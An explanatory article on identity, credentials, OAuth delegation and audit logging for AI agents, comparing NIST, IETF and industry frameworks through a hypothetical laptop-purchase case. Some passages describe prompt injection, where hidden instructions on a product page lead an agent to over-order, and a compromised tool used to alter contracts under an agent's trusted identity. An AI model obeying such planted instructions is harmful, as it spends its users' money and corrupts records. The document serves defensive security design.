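# Agent identity and attributable actions in security frameworks for autonomous AI agents

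## How software proves who it is and acts for someone else

In computer security, an AI agent's identity is the set of names, credentials and permissions that lets systems distinguish the agent from the person who set it to work. An action is attributable when a record links it to the agent that performed it and to the authority under which that agent acted. Both ideas come from identity and access management, the branch of security that deals with who is making a request and what that requester may do. It first covered employees with passwords and later programs with keys. AI agents do not fit neatly into either group, because an agent is a program that follows a person's instructions but works out its own steps. Government agencies and standards bodies have begun to publish frameworks to address this problem.

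In a hypothetical case, Alice, who works in a company's purchasing department, asks agent P to buy 40 laptops for at most $60,000. P asks a second agent, Q, to compare prices and place the order, and Q calls the ordering system of a supplier, S. S receives an order for 400 laptops. Alice's limit allowed $1,500 per laptop, and at that price the order comes to $600,000. The only record is a log line that reads "Alice ordered 400 laptops," which mentions neither agent.

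### How an agent calls a tool

An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives nearly the same definition and excludes systems that only look up documents and answer questions.

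The model takes in and produces text, and the program around it carries out the actions. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and the parameters it expects. When the model produces text in the agreed form, such as an order for 40 units of a product, the program turns that text into a network request and adds the reply to what the model reads next. The model then produces another step. One instruction from Alice may set off dozens of these rounds, and some agents also start sub-agents for parts of the job, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes.

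Many tools are thin wrappers around interfaces that companies built years ago for ordinary software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, began without any authentication. Its developers have been adding it since. S's ordering system therefore receives a request much like any other, and the request may contain no sign that a model composed it.

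Alice's input to the agent is less orderly. South contrasts agents with conventional programs, where a button click is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent may get a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread, and has to infer from that how much authority it has. It also reads web pages and tool replies, where an attacker can plant instructions, a technique called prompt injection.

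### Identification, authentication and authorisation

A principal is a person, organisation or program that a system can identify and give permissions to. Alice is a principal on her company's systems. Whether P and Q are principals depends on how somebody set them up.

Identification gives an entity a name. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to only one entity in a given context. "Purchasing-agent-Q" could serve as an agent identifier, but any program can write those words into a request, so the name alone doesn't prove who sent it. Authentication requires the sender to show control of a credential, which only the rightful holder of the name should have. Authorisation comes last and is the decision to grant or refuse the request. Q may authenticate successfully and still lack permission to order 400 units of an item.

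NIST wrote these definitions for people. Its glossary says that a subject can generally be a device or a piece of software, but that in the guidelines the word means only a natural person. Booth and colleagues asked the public open questions about applying the scheme to agents, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to grant it the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

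A service that deals with an agent acting for a user must also authenticate two parties. In South's account, it must confirm that the agent software is what it claims to be, and separately confirm who the user is and which permissions that user meant to hand over. If it checks only the user, it can confirm that Alice logged in this morning but has no information about P.

### Passwords, service accounts, keys and tokens

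The simplest credential is a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that arise when a person gives one to another program. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form. It gets far more access than the task needs, with no time limit. The owner can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. Yet it has quickly become common for users to give agents their personal and work credentials, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity.

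A service account avoids the lending. It belongs to a program, has its own name and permissions, and keeps Q's actions separate from Alice's. But administrators can tell agents apart this way only if each agent has its own account. If ten agents share one, the log shows the account but not which agent used it. The account name alone also doesn't show who asked for the work.

Programs often authenticate to an application programming interface (API), the part of a service that other programs use, with an API key. The service issues this long string to a developer, whose program sends it with every call. According to NIST, API keys do not prove identity, because any person or program that has the key can make the call, and they tend to give access to the whole service instead of only the part that the task requires. Developers leave keys in configuration files and logs, where others find them.

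A signed token carries more information. It contains statements about identity or permissions, often in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT). The issuer signs it with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a mathematically related public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. S can therefore confirm that the issuer wrote "the holder may place orders until 3 p.m." and that nobody has since changed the time to midnight.

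The signature does not show who is holding the token. A companion document, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The program sends the token in a header of its web request, and anyone who copies it along the way can use it until it expires. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers often log the addresses, and the tokens could be copied from the logs.

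Proof of possession closes that gap. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) standardised a method for it in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, and Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* describes it for programmers. The program holds its own key pair, and the service that issues the token ties the token to the public key. With each request, the program sends a short proof, itself a JWT, that it holds the matching private key. This stops someone who finds the token in a log file from using it. An attacker who takes over the machine where Q runs and can use Q's private key can still use the token. The method also doesn't help if planted text has misled Q, because the real Q then sends the wrong order with the real key.

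### OAuth and its four roles

OAuth is the standard way to let one program use another on a person's behalf without giving it the person's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published version 2.0 in 2012. In the specification's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site.

The framework has four roles. The user, or "resource owner", can grant access to something. The client is the program that wants the access. The resource server holds the thing in question, and the authorization server decides on requests for access and issues tokens. For the moment, leave Q out and let P order directly from S. Alice is then the user, P the client and S's ordering system the resource server, and the authorization server is one that S trusts. The exchange runs in six steps:

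1. P requests authorisation from Alice, preferably by sending her browser to the authorization server.
2. Alice logs in there and approves. P receives an authorization grant, a credential that stands for her approval.
3. P authenticates itself to the authorization server and presents the grant.
4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token.
5. P sends the access token to S's ordering system with its request.
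6. The ordering system validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

P never receives Alice's password. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which lists what it permits, and it can be narrower than the grant behind it. But scopes are short strings that each authorization server defines, and the framework doesn't require a server to have one for "at most $60,000". A client can also obtain a token with its own credentials and no user. That would suit an agent that restocks a warehouse every night, but there would be no user to trace the transaction to.

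MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, and Booth and colleagues report that it follows the draft of the next version, OAuth 2.1. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) was at its sixteenth revision in September 2026, and the IETF had not yet approved it as a standard.

The six steps do not fully cover the laptop case. They provide for one client, but two agents stand between Alice and S. Hardt also leaves the contents of the token to other specifications, so the deployment determines whether S can tell from a token that a program, not Alice herself, is placing the order.

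### Acting for Alice or acting as Alice

Those contents determine whether P and Q are acting by delegation or impersonation. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish the two in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard for trading one token for another. When principal A impersonates principal B, A has B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is acting as B's representative.

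Impersonation in this sense is a design that an organisation may choose, not an attack. Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonation token that covers few rights, expires soon or works only once. Such a token could limit Q to a single order, but S's records would still show only Alice. A delegation token typically names both the subject whose authority is being used and the actor using it. The standard provides a way to nest earlier actors inside the token for longer chains, and it lets the authorization server decide whether to issue a delegation token at all.

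In practice, much agent traffic relies on impersonation. South writes that services often log calls an agent makes for a user the same way they log the user's own calls. On a personal computer, impersonation does not require OAuth. NIST describes people who run agents locally under their own user accounts for convenience, which lets the agents act as them and access everything the account can.

### Attribution, accountability and non-repudiation

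If S's log did name Q, and named Alice as the source of Q's authority, that would be attribution. It would not settle accountability, the duty of a person or organisation to answer for the action, because Q cannot pay for 360 surplus laptops. Security writing does not clearly separate the two terms. Most of the definitions of "accountability" in NIST's online glossary concern tracing actions uniquely to an entity, which is attribution. One, from a National Security Agency manual on handling keys, makes an individual "answerable to proper authority", which is accountability in the everyday sense. A framework that calls for accountable agents may therefore require only better logs.

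Non-repudiation is evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action or an approval. Several definitions under NIST's *non-repudiation* entry require that a third party be able to check this evidence, which rules out some otherwise sound cryptography. Suppose Alice's company and S share one secret key and use it to compute a checksum, called a message authentication code, over every order. Each knows that no outsider forged the order, but neither can prove to a court which of them wrote it, because both hold the key. NIST therefore says that digital signatures support non-repudiation and message authentication codes do not.

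An ordinary log is even weaker evidence. Tampere University points out in a course text that a log may protect its stored entries even if someone manipulated them before they were stored. Even a signature shows only that someone used a key, not that the person responsible for the key had read the order. NIST warns that people who face too many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, which undermines the non-repudiation that the approvals were meant to provide.

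### What one line in a log leaves open

The log entry "Alice ordered 400 laptops" could have at least six explanations. Alice may have typed 400 herself. P may have changed 40 to 400 when it briefed Q, or Q may have done so when it filled in the order. A product page that Q read while comparing prices may have contained hidden instructions for agents to buy in bulk. Someone may have copied a bearer token from a configuration file and used it to place the order without any agent. Or S's system may have stored the wrong figure. If P and Q work by impersonation, S can receive a valid token in Alice's name in all six cases and write the same entry.

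Better identification in the logs would help narrow down who or what was responsible for an action, but would not settle it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they record each step under the trusted agent's identity. In another scenario, several agents share the work of approving payments and one goes wrong. Each agent handled only a small part of the task and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to work out which component or design choice was at fault.

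An investigator at Alice's company would want to know at least the following:

- Which agents took part, which running copy of each, and who operates Q?
- What credential did S's system accept, whose name was on it, and could anyone but Q have presented it?
- What exactly did Alice authorise, and where is the evidence of it?
- Did the limits of 40 laptops and $60,000 reach Q, and did they reach S in a form that its system could enforce?
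- At which step did 40 become 400, and what had the agent read just before?
- Did a person approve the final order, and what was on the screen at the time?
- Who wrote each log entry, and could an agent or an administrator have altered it afterwards?
- Could anyone have withdrawn Q's access before S accepted the order, and how long would the withdrawal have taken to reach S?
- Who has to answer for the other 360 laptops?

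## Which frameworks address agent identity and what force they have

The documents recommending that companies give AI agents their own identities are mostly drafts, voluntary guidance and papers from industry groups. A company can ignore them without penalty unless it has promised a customer, insurer or regulator that it will follow them.

The wording of these frameworks can make them seem more binding than they are. Technical specifications often use "MUST" in capitals, which by the IETF's convention marks what a product has to do to conform to the document. The word does not oblige anyone to conform. Some of the firmest sentences about agents are in an IETF draft that, according to its cover note, should be cited only as "work in progress". NIST, whose publications US federal agencies often have to follow, has so far published mainly questions and blog posts on the subject.

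Voluntary documents can become binding through federal rules or contracts. Federal rules require agencies to choose the security controls for their systems from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53. A private company can write an industry paper into a contract, and if the paper requires a separate account for each agent, a supplier that let ten agents share one account would be in breach.

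### NIST's concept paper

NIST writes standards and guidelines but does not regulate companies. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative for its work with industry on agents. By then, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had issued a request for information about securing agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, had also published the concept paper on agent identity by Booth and colleagues. The paper was an initial public draft, released on 5 February and open for comment until 2 April.

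The paper proposes a project. Booth and colleagues named five areas that it might explore:

- **Identification.** Access systems should be able to tell agents from people, and to manage how much an agent may do, from actions that a person approves to fully autonomous ones.
- **Authorisation.** The project would use OAuth and policy-based access control to grant rights to agents and to enforce decisions based on an agent's identity.
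- **Access delegation.** This area links particular users to agents, so that someone remains accountable for what the software does.
- **Logging and transparency.** Records should connect each action to the non-human entity that took it, and show what data and outcomes it produced.
- **Tracking data flows.** The project would keep a history of user prompts and input data, so that an organisation can judge the risk of an action an agent is about to take.

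In the laptop case, tracking data flows would help most with testing the theory that a product page contained hidden instructions, because an investigator could see what Q had read before it filled in the order. Withdrawing access comes up in a question about managing agents' keys and in the description of a standard for creating and removing accounts. Prompt injection gets a group of questions, but neither topic is an area of its own.

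The project would start with agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues suggested three settings: office work such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents, security analysis, and software development. They excluded external agents from untrusted sources, though a later phase might cover public-facing agents and agents used by individuals. Alice's employer could therefore expect help with managing P and Q. The supplier would get less help, because Q is an external agent to the supplier.

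NIST is considering existing standards for agent identity and does not plan to invent a new system. Besides MCP and OAuth, the candidates include OpenID Connect, which adds user authentication to OAuth; the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which issues cryptographic identities to workloads (running pieces of software that a system treats as principals); the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which creates, updates and removes accounts across systems; and Next Generation Access Control, a standard for expressing access policies. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with an example that NCCoE engineers build in their laboratories. The guide would be advisory, and the concept paper states that organisations remain responsible for assessing their own risks before adopting any measure it describes.

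### From 600 responses to a set of tenets

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors. NIST has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub.

The project is at an early stage. NCCoE's official page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and still describes the work as a potential project. The centre now publishes material and reviews feedback on a rolling basis instead of setting a fixed comment period. It has not yet decided whether a demonstration or some other product would be most useful, and it would draft a project description before building anything.

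"SI" on that page stands for "Super Intelligence". The NCCoE uses it where the February concept paper had "AI", but otherwise describes the agents in almost the same words. An "SI agent" in a current NIST document is therefore the kind of software that the concept paper called an AI agent, not a machine far more capable than people. The page keeps "AI" in the concept paper's title, so a search of NIST's site for its work on agent identity may need both terms.

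NIST's views have become firmer since its February concept paper, which consisted mostly of questions. In the 27 August blog post *Back to the Future*, NIST said that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It said existing protocols could meet many of the needs of companies that run their own agents, but it was less confident about consumers' agents. A shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent authenticators that could be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

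Booth (2026) published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy on 27 October. The August post had described the next one as covering principles for durable agent design. Tenets in a blog post are advice to designers and bind no one. Readers may mistake such advice for requirements. One commenter on the August post described a product as "remarkably NIST compliant", although neither the concept paper nor that post sets requirements a product could comply with.

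Two other pieces of NIST's work are closer to formal guidance. On 15 September NIST finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These are very probably its Interagency Report 8587, which the concept paper lists among the relevant guidelines and which the August post still described as a draft. They cover tokens in general, so they are relevant to agents but not specific to them.

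The other is a set of overlays for SP 800-53. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed one overlay for single-agent systems and another for multi-agent systems. Because agencies already have to work from the catalogue, finished overlays would probably have more practical effect than anything else NIST has begun on agents. Attribit ID reported in a briefing for company boards that NIST had not published either overlay by March 2026.

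### The IETF draft

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), engineers at identity, cloud and security companies, make a more detailed technical proposal in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They treat an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it reaches a stopping point. They wrote the document because they saw many groups developing identity schemes for agents in isolation, often reinventing existing mechanisms, and worried that the schemes would not work together.

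The Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, is a conceptual model that combines existing protocols and, like NIST's work, adds no new one. Each agent has an identifier and a credential. The next layers are attestation, which is evidence about what software is running and where, and a way to deliver credentials to the agent while it runs. Authentication and authorisation build on those layers. Monitoring can change an agent's permissions in response to its behaviour. The model also includes policies for the whole system and checks that the system follows them. One or more products could implement it.

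The model covers an agent's interactions with its user, its language model and its tools. A tool may be another agent, so the model extends from P to Q. It does not cover interactions among the tools.

The first version of the draft, from March 2026, uses the IETF's capitalised words to show how binding each requirement is. Each agent MUST have exactly one identifier of a given type and MUST hold a credential cryptographically bound to that identifier. Credentials SHOULD be short-lived, which means an implementer can depart from the rule for a good reason. They MAY include further details about the agent, which means this is optional. Giving an agent a ten-year API key fails to follow the draft but breaks no rule outside it.

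Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version lapses after six months at most. This one had four authors in March and six by its fourth version, dated 6 July, according to the IETF's public record for Kasselman and colleagues. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) then adopted it, and a working-group document named draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced it. Adoption changed the draft's standing, because the text now belongs to the group instead of the six authors. But the group can still rewrite any of the requirements, and the IETF as a whole would still have to agree before publication. The March version was intended as "Informational", a category the IETF uses for documents that describe or advise, and not as an internet standard.

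Work on auditing is less advanced. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reported on the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses for subjects without a working group, often to help decide whether to form one.

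Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, asks why anyone wants to identify agents in the first place. One reason is to settle liability when an agent overspends. A service might also want to recognise an agent so that it can offer information in a more efficient form, block malicious requests, or protect a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. These purposes call for different information. A service could send an agent a plain price list without knowing anything about its user, and could even confirm that the agent has authority to buy without learning who granted it. Flanagan's point is in some tension with NIST's position that an agent's identity should be bound to its user's. A company may need that link in its own records, but that doesn't mean every service the agent visits should see it.

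### Industry groups

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common web software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Entry ASI03 is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". The list is a guide to risks, and developers use such lists to decide what to check.

In *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management: A New Approach* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, considers the established login and authorisation protocols inadequate for agents. It proposes a framework based on digitally signed credentials and decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on one central registry. NIST and the IETF authors assume instead that existing protocols are the right base and need extending. All of them want agents to have their own identities, but they disagree about how much of the existing protocols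 can be kept.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* is a finished document, version 1.0, dated 20 March 2026. It comes from the workstream on secure design patterns for agentic systems at the coalition, an industry body whose founding members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper calls its core principles "agentic identity imperatives", but they have no force for a company that hasn't chosen to adopt them.

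The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published South's white paper through its community group on AI and identity on 7 October 2025 as a call to action. The group's threat-modelling team later answered NIST's request for information. In that reply, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems and what those systems can deliver. Agents need fine-grained answers about access, but the infrastructure that should provide them is still maturing. The white paper analyses these problems but is not a specification that a product can implement.

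Other respondents to NIST wanted much the same thing. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), summarising the filings, listed several organisations that asked for agents to have distinct identities with verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed:

- Okta, which sells identity management, asked for "first-class digital identities".
- GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an Agent Name Service anchored in domain names.
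- Ericsson compared agents to "new insiders" in a network where no user or program gets automatic trust.
- Twilio, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation were also on the list.

The institute found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NIST wrote them for people, so gaps are to be expected.

### Government guidance and law

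Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary. The framework covers agent governance as a whole, including agent identity and human responsibility for agents.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the source of the earlier example of a compromised procurement agent, is joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate released in 2026 with partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It is also advisory, so a private company does not break the law by declining to follow it. It may still influence what auditors and public-sector customers expect, because it comes from government security agencies. According to *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*, a blog post from Entrust, which sells identity products, the guidance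 warns of attackers who impersonate agents and steal their credentials to work inside trusted processes.

Unlike voluntary frameworks, the European Union's AI Act is law, and it includes logging duties for high-risk AI systems. Those duties cover the system and its uses, and the Act has no separate rules for agent identity.

### Shared authors and shared sources

Many bodies ask for distinct agent identities, but they represent a smaller number of independent opinions.

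NIST's output on agent identity comes largely from the same few people. Fisher and Galluzzo worked on the concept paper and both blog posts, and Booth worked on the paper and the October post. The August post also draws its topics from comments on the concept paper and from conversations with people in the field, so when NIST and the identity industry agree, NIST is partly repeating what the industry told it. In that post, NIST wrote that companies and identity vendors were "aligned" on giving agents their own identities, and that many vendors were already building registries and credentials for them. Okta and NIST are plainly part of the same discussion, and both use the expression "first-class", though that alone doesn't show that one took it from the other.

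The IETF draft has similar ties. Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, one of its authors, also co-wrote the standards for proof of possession and token exchange. Aaron Parecki, who had become an author of the draft by July, is also an author of OAuth 2.1. Other authors in March worked for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services and Zscaler. They know the existing protocols well and have professional and commercial reasons to want agents to use them. NIST's concept paper and the draft both rely on OAuth and SPIFFE. NIST's October title also uses the term "agent identity management systems", which Kasselman and colleagues had defined in March.

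The groups also cite one another's work. The OpenID Foundation based some of its answers to NIST on its own white paper, and drew on OWASP and MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues methods of attack. The IETF draft builds on the foundation's standard for sharing security signals between services, and NIST's concept paper lists OpenID Connect. A weakness in the shared protocols that all these groups overlooked could carry over into every document.

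The advice may still be right. Separate accounts for separate agents would have improved the supplier's log regardless of who proposed them, and specialists who have spent years on stolen tokens have good reason to dislike permanent API keys. But the agreement is better evidence that distinct identities are sound practice than that today's protocols will be enough. Several readers of NIST's August post doubted that the protocols will be enough. One argued that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Another, from the company Hushmesh, objected that a protocol can verify an agent's credential without verifying the operators, servers and key management behind it, and that these hidden dependencies add up when agents from different organisations work together. Hushmesh offers its own alternative, but its objection applies directly to S, which cannot see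 how Alice's employer runs Q.

### What NIST and the IETF authors cover

NIST's two substantive texts and the March version of the IETF draft all cover identity and delegation, but cover revocation less thoroughly. The entries below show whether each text covers a subject and in what form, because a question in a concept paper has much less force than a requirement.

| Subject | Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | NIST, August 2026 | Kasselman and colleagues, March 2026 |
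|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Initial public draft | Blog post | Individual draft, since replaced by a working-group draft |
| Identity | Area of interest, with open questions | Recommends separate identifiers and credentials | Requires a unique identifier and a bound credential |
| Delegation | Area of interest, with open questions | Recommends delegation over shared credentials | Uses OAuth and keeps the user's identity alongside the agent's |
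| Audit | Area of interest; asks how to make logs tamper-proof | Discusses accountability and non-repudiation, but not the contents of logs | Includes audit records and monitoring in the model |
| Revocation | One question about keys; lists SCIM as a way to revoke identities | No direct treatment; favours short-lived credentials | Offers short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation; monitoring can change permissions |

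## What an agent identifier names and how long it lasts

Most frameworks that call for a separate identity for each agent also call for that identity to last, but they attach it to different things. Suppose Alice's employer keeps P running for months but starts a new copy of Q for every order, and each copy shuts down after two minutes. The name "purchasing-agent-Q" could then refer to the copy that placed Tuesday's order, to the program behind every copy, or to the job of placing orders, whichever program does it. An investigator who finds the name in the supplier's log needs to know which of these it refers to.

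### Three meanings of "persistent"

In the July 2026 version of their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues give an agent a lasting identifier and short-lived credentials. A thief who copies a credential has little time to use it. The agent keeps its identifier when the system replaces expired credentials, so log entries from before and after each renewal show the same identifier.

Copies of a short-lived agent like Q can share a lasting registry record. The company keeps one entry for Q, and each running copy gets a temporary identity that points back to it. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends that each running instance have its own identity, derived from an "agent card" that covers the agent's code, configuration and policy. When a copy of Q ends after two minutes, the card and the log remain.

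"Persistent" can also describe a history that follows an agent between systems. S might want to know whether Q has placed honest orders with other suppliers. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) provide for this in the Cloud Security Alliance's paper on agent identity, using signed statements about an agent's reputation that the agent can present anywhere. Such a history needs a name that unrelated organisations all recognise, which reduces privacy.

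One kind of persistence doesn't guarantee the others. A company can keep P's name unchanged for three years and have no record of which model P used last March. Any reputation that suppliers attach to the name survives even when the company replaces the entire system behind it.

### What an identifier looks like

A SPIFFE identifier has two parts, a trust domain and a path. The trust domain is the set of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities, and the path picks out one workload within it. P's identifier might be:

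`spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing/p`

The IETF draft gives each agent one identifier, which must follow the WIMSE working group's format. A SPIFFE identifier qualifies. The identifier looks like a web address, but it only has to be unique, not to work as one.

The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample identifier whose path ends in "roles/invoice-agent", which names a role. Two instances of the invoice agent would share this identifier unless the company added something to tell them apart, so it suits a registry record better than a running instance. However, the coalition also recommends a separate identity for each running instance.

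Readable paths also go out of date. If P moves from purchasing to finance, its employer must either keep a misleading path or issue a new identifier and lose the link to P's old log entries. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) avoids this problem by using identifiers that mean nothing to outsiders, such as one ending in "agent/7f3d9a2e". The platform that hosts the agent must never change an identifier or give it to another agent. Services must not base access decisions on patterns in the identifier. The agent's readable name is sent separately, and anyone can change it without affecting the identifier.

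Without the ban on reuse, the employer could retire P and give its identifier to a new agent. Last year's orders would then appear to be the new agent's work, and the new agent would also get any of P's permissions that nobody had removed.

Carleton wrote the draft for platforms that host many agents for each customer. On these platforms, the person who creates an agent usually cannot issue credentials at the services it will use, so in practice all the customer's agents share one credential. Under the proposal, an administrator approves the platform's issuer once, and services then accept agents that are new to them. It is an early individual draft with many unfinished sections. Carleton works at Anthropic but does not present the draft as the company's position. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would not cover P and Q when they buy laptops for Alice.

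Huang and colleagues prefer decentralised identifiers, such as "did:example:agent123". Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, explain that the owner creates the identifier from a public key, and that other systems can use it to look up a document containing the agent's keys and contact points. They argue that central naming works poorly for agents that people copy and retire at machine speed across platforms that share no trusted registrar. That argument is stronger for S than for Alice's employer, which can act as registrar for its own agents.

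### What the frameworks keep fixed

In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)". They also asked whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce that. In its August post, NIST wrote that credentials and authorisations for short-lived agents need to be short-lived too. That answers how long Q's credential should last, but not whether a copy of Q run tomorrow should have the same name.

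SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends a long-lived identity that belongs to an organisation, with temporary permissions for each task or session. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, would also tie the identity to the hardware and software where the agent runs. The two recommendations are hard to combine because companies often replace servers and update software. An employer that moved an agent to a new machine would need a rule for transferring its identity.

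Kasselman and colleagues state that access decisions, delegation and audit records all depend on an identifier "remaining stable for the lifetime of the workload identity". In their section on identifiers, they don't specify which events end that lifetime. P's employer therefore can't change P's identifier during that lifetime, but it can decide for itself when P has become a different workload. The WIMSE group could still specify these events in its own draft.

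The Cloud Security Alliance's paper goes beyond a static label. Huang and colleagues want a verifiable profile that covers an agent's origin, purpose, capabilities, behaviour and relationships. They define an instance as the running software and model together with its state, memory and history of interactions at a given moment. Different rules apply to different agents:

- A long-lived agent keeps its identifier through restarts, "as long as core attributes and memory persist".
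- Each run of a short-lived agent gets a new identifier, even if the run lasts only seconds.
- A copy gets its own identifier and a record of the agent it came from.
- A sub-agent gets its own identifier and a verifiable link to the agent that started it.

Under these rules, P would keep one identifier for months, while Q would get a new one for every order. An agent can also request a temporary identifier for a particular task. The issuer checks the agent's main identifier and the relevant policy before granting the temporary one.

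The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a persistent identity that lasts for the agent's entire lifecycle, and elsewhere a short-lived identity that matches the agent's current code and model. These are compatible if the persistent identity belongs to the registered agent and the short-lived one to each running copy. The coalition doesn't say this explicitly, so two companies could follow the same paper and put quite different names in their logs.

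It also allows an identity to be scoped to one version of a model, one function (such as reconciling bills), or one running instance. When the company moves to the next model version, an identity scoped to the old version ends, but one scoped to a function can continue.

### What a registry entry contains

A registry is an organisation's list of its agents. The following entry for P uses invented values and combines requests from several frameworks.

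| Field | Sample entry for P | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://buyer.example/agents/purchasing/p` | Kasselman and colleagues require an identifier of this type; Coalition for Secure AI and Huang and colleagues ask for an identifier but allow other formats |
| Owner | Purchasing systems team; contact: Ben | Coalition for Secure AI, Huang and colleagues, SpruceID |
| Purpose | Buy office equipment from approved suppliers | Huang and colleagues |
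| Model version | Version 4.1, with a hash of the model's files | Huang and colleagues; Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the version |
| Permitted tools | Supplier search; requests to Q | Huang and colleagues; SpruceID asks for authorised capabilities; optional for Coalition for Secure AI |
| Status | Active | Coalition for Secure AI, Huang and colleagues |

Huang and colleagues come closest to asking for the whole entry, but they would put the information in the agent's identity document and signed credentials. The IETF draft requires only one of these fields, the identifier. Booth and colleagues asked which metadata is essential but did not propose a list.

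The coalition's registry also records which running identities may use the entry and how risky the agent is. It keeps an agent's identity separate from its permissions, whereas Huang and colleagues include the list of permitted tools in the identity itself. If P gets a new tool, its employer therefore has to update P's identity information under their scheme, but under the coalition's it could leave that information unchanged and update an access policy instead.

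"Owner" can mean several parties. Huang and colleagues list an agent's creator, deployer, owner and controller, which may belong to different companies. SpruceID wants a chain that leads back to a responsible legal person, either a human or an organisation. In the surplus laptops example, an investigator would first need to identify the team that can explain P's settings, and later the company that has to pay.

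The entry would not have stopped the order, because P's status was active and buying 400 laptops fits its purpose and uses its permitted tools. Huang and colleagues want the purpose to be machine-readable so that a system could reject an order for something unrelated, such as a delivery van. The limit of 40 laptops came from Alice's request and would normally differ from one task to the next, so it belongs with her delegation to P, not in P's permanent record.

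### When the model or memory changes

If the employer upgraded P's model the night before the order, P could keep its identifier under the IETF draft, and nothing would require the log to mention the upgrade. The coalition recommends recording code and model versions so that investigators can connect an action to the agent's state at the time. This works only if the registry keeps the old values. If the employer overwrites "version 4.0" with "version 4.1", nobody can later tell which version handled Alice's request.

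Huang and colleagues' proposal is harder to apply here. They list the software version and a hash of the model among an agent's core attributes, and they let a long-lived agent keep its identifier as long as those attributes persist. Taken literally, this rule would end P's identity when P is upgraded. But they also ask for the date of the last update and information on how to update the model securely, which would make little sense if every update produced a new agent. Keeping P's identifier and recording the new version under it is probably safest.

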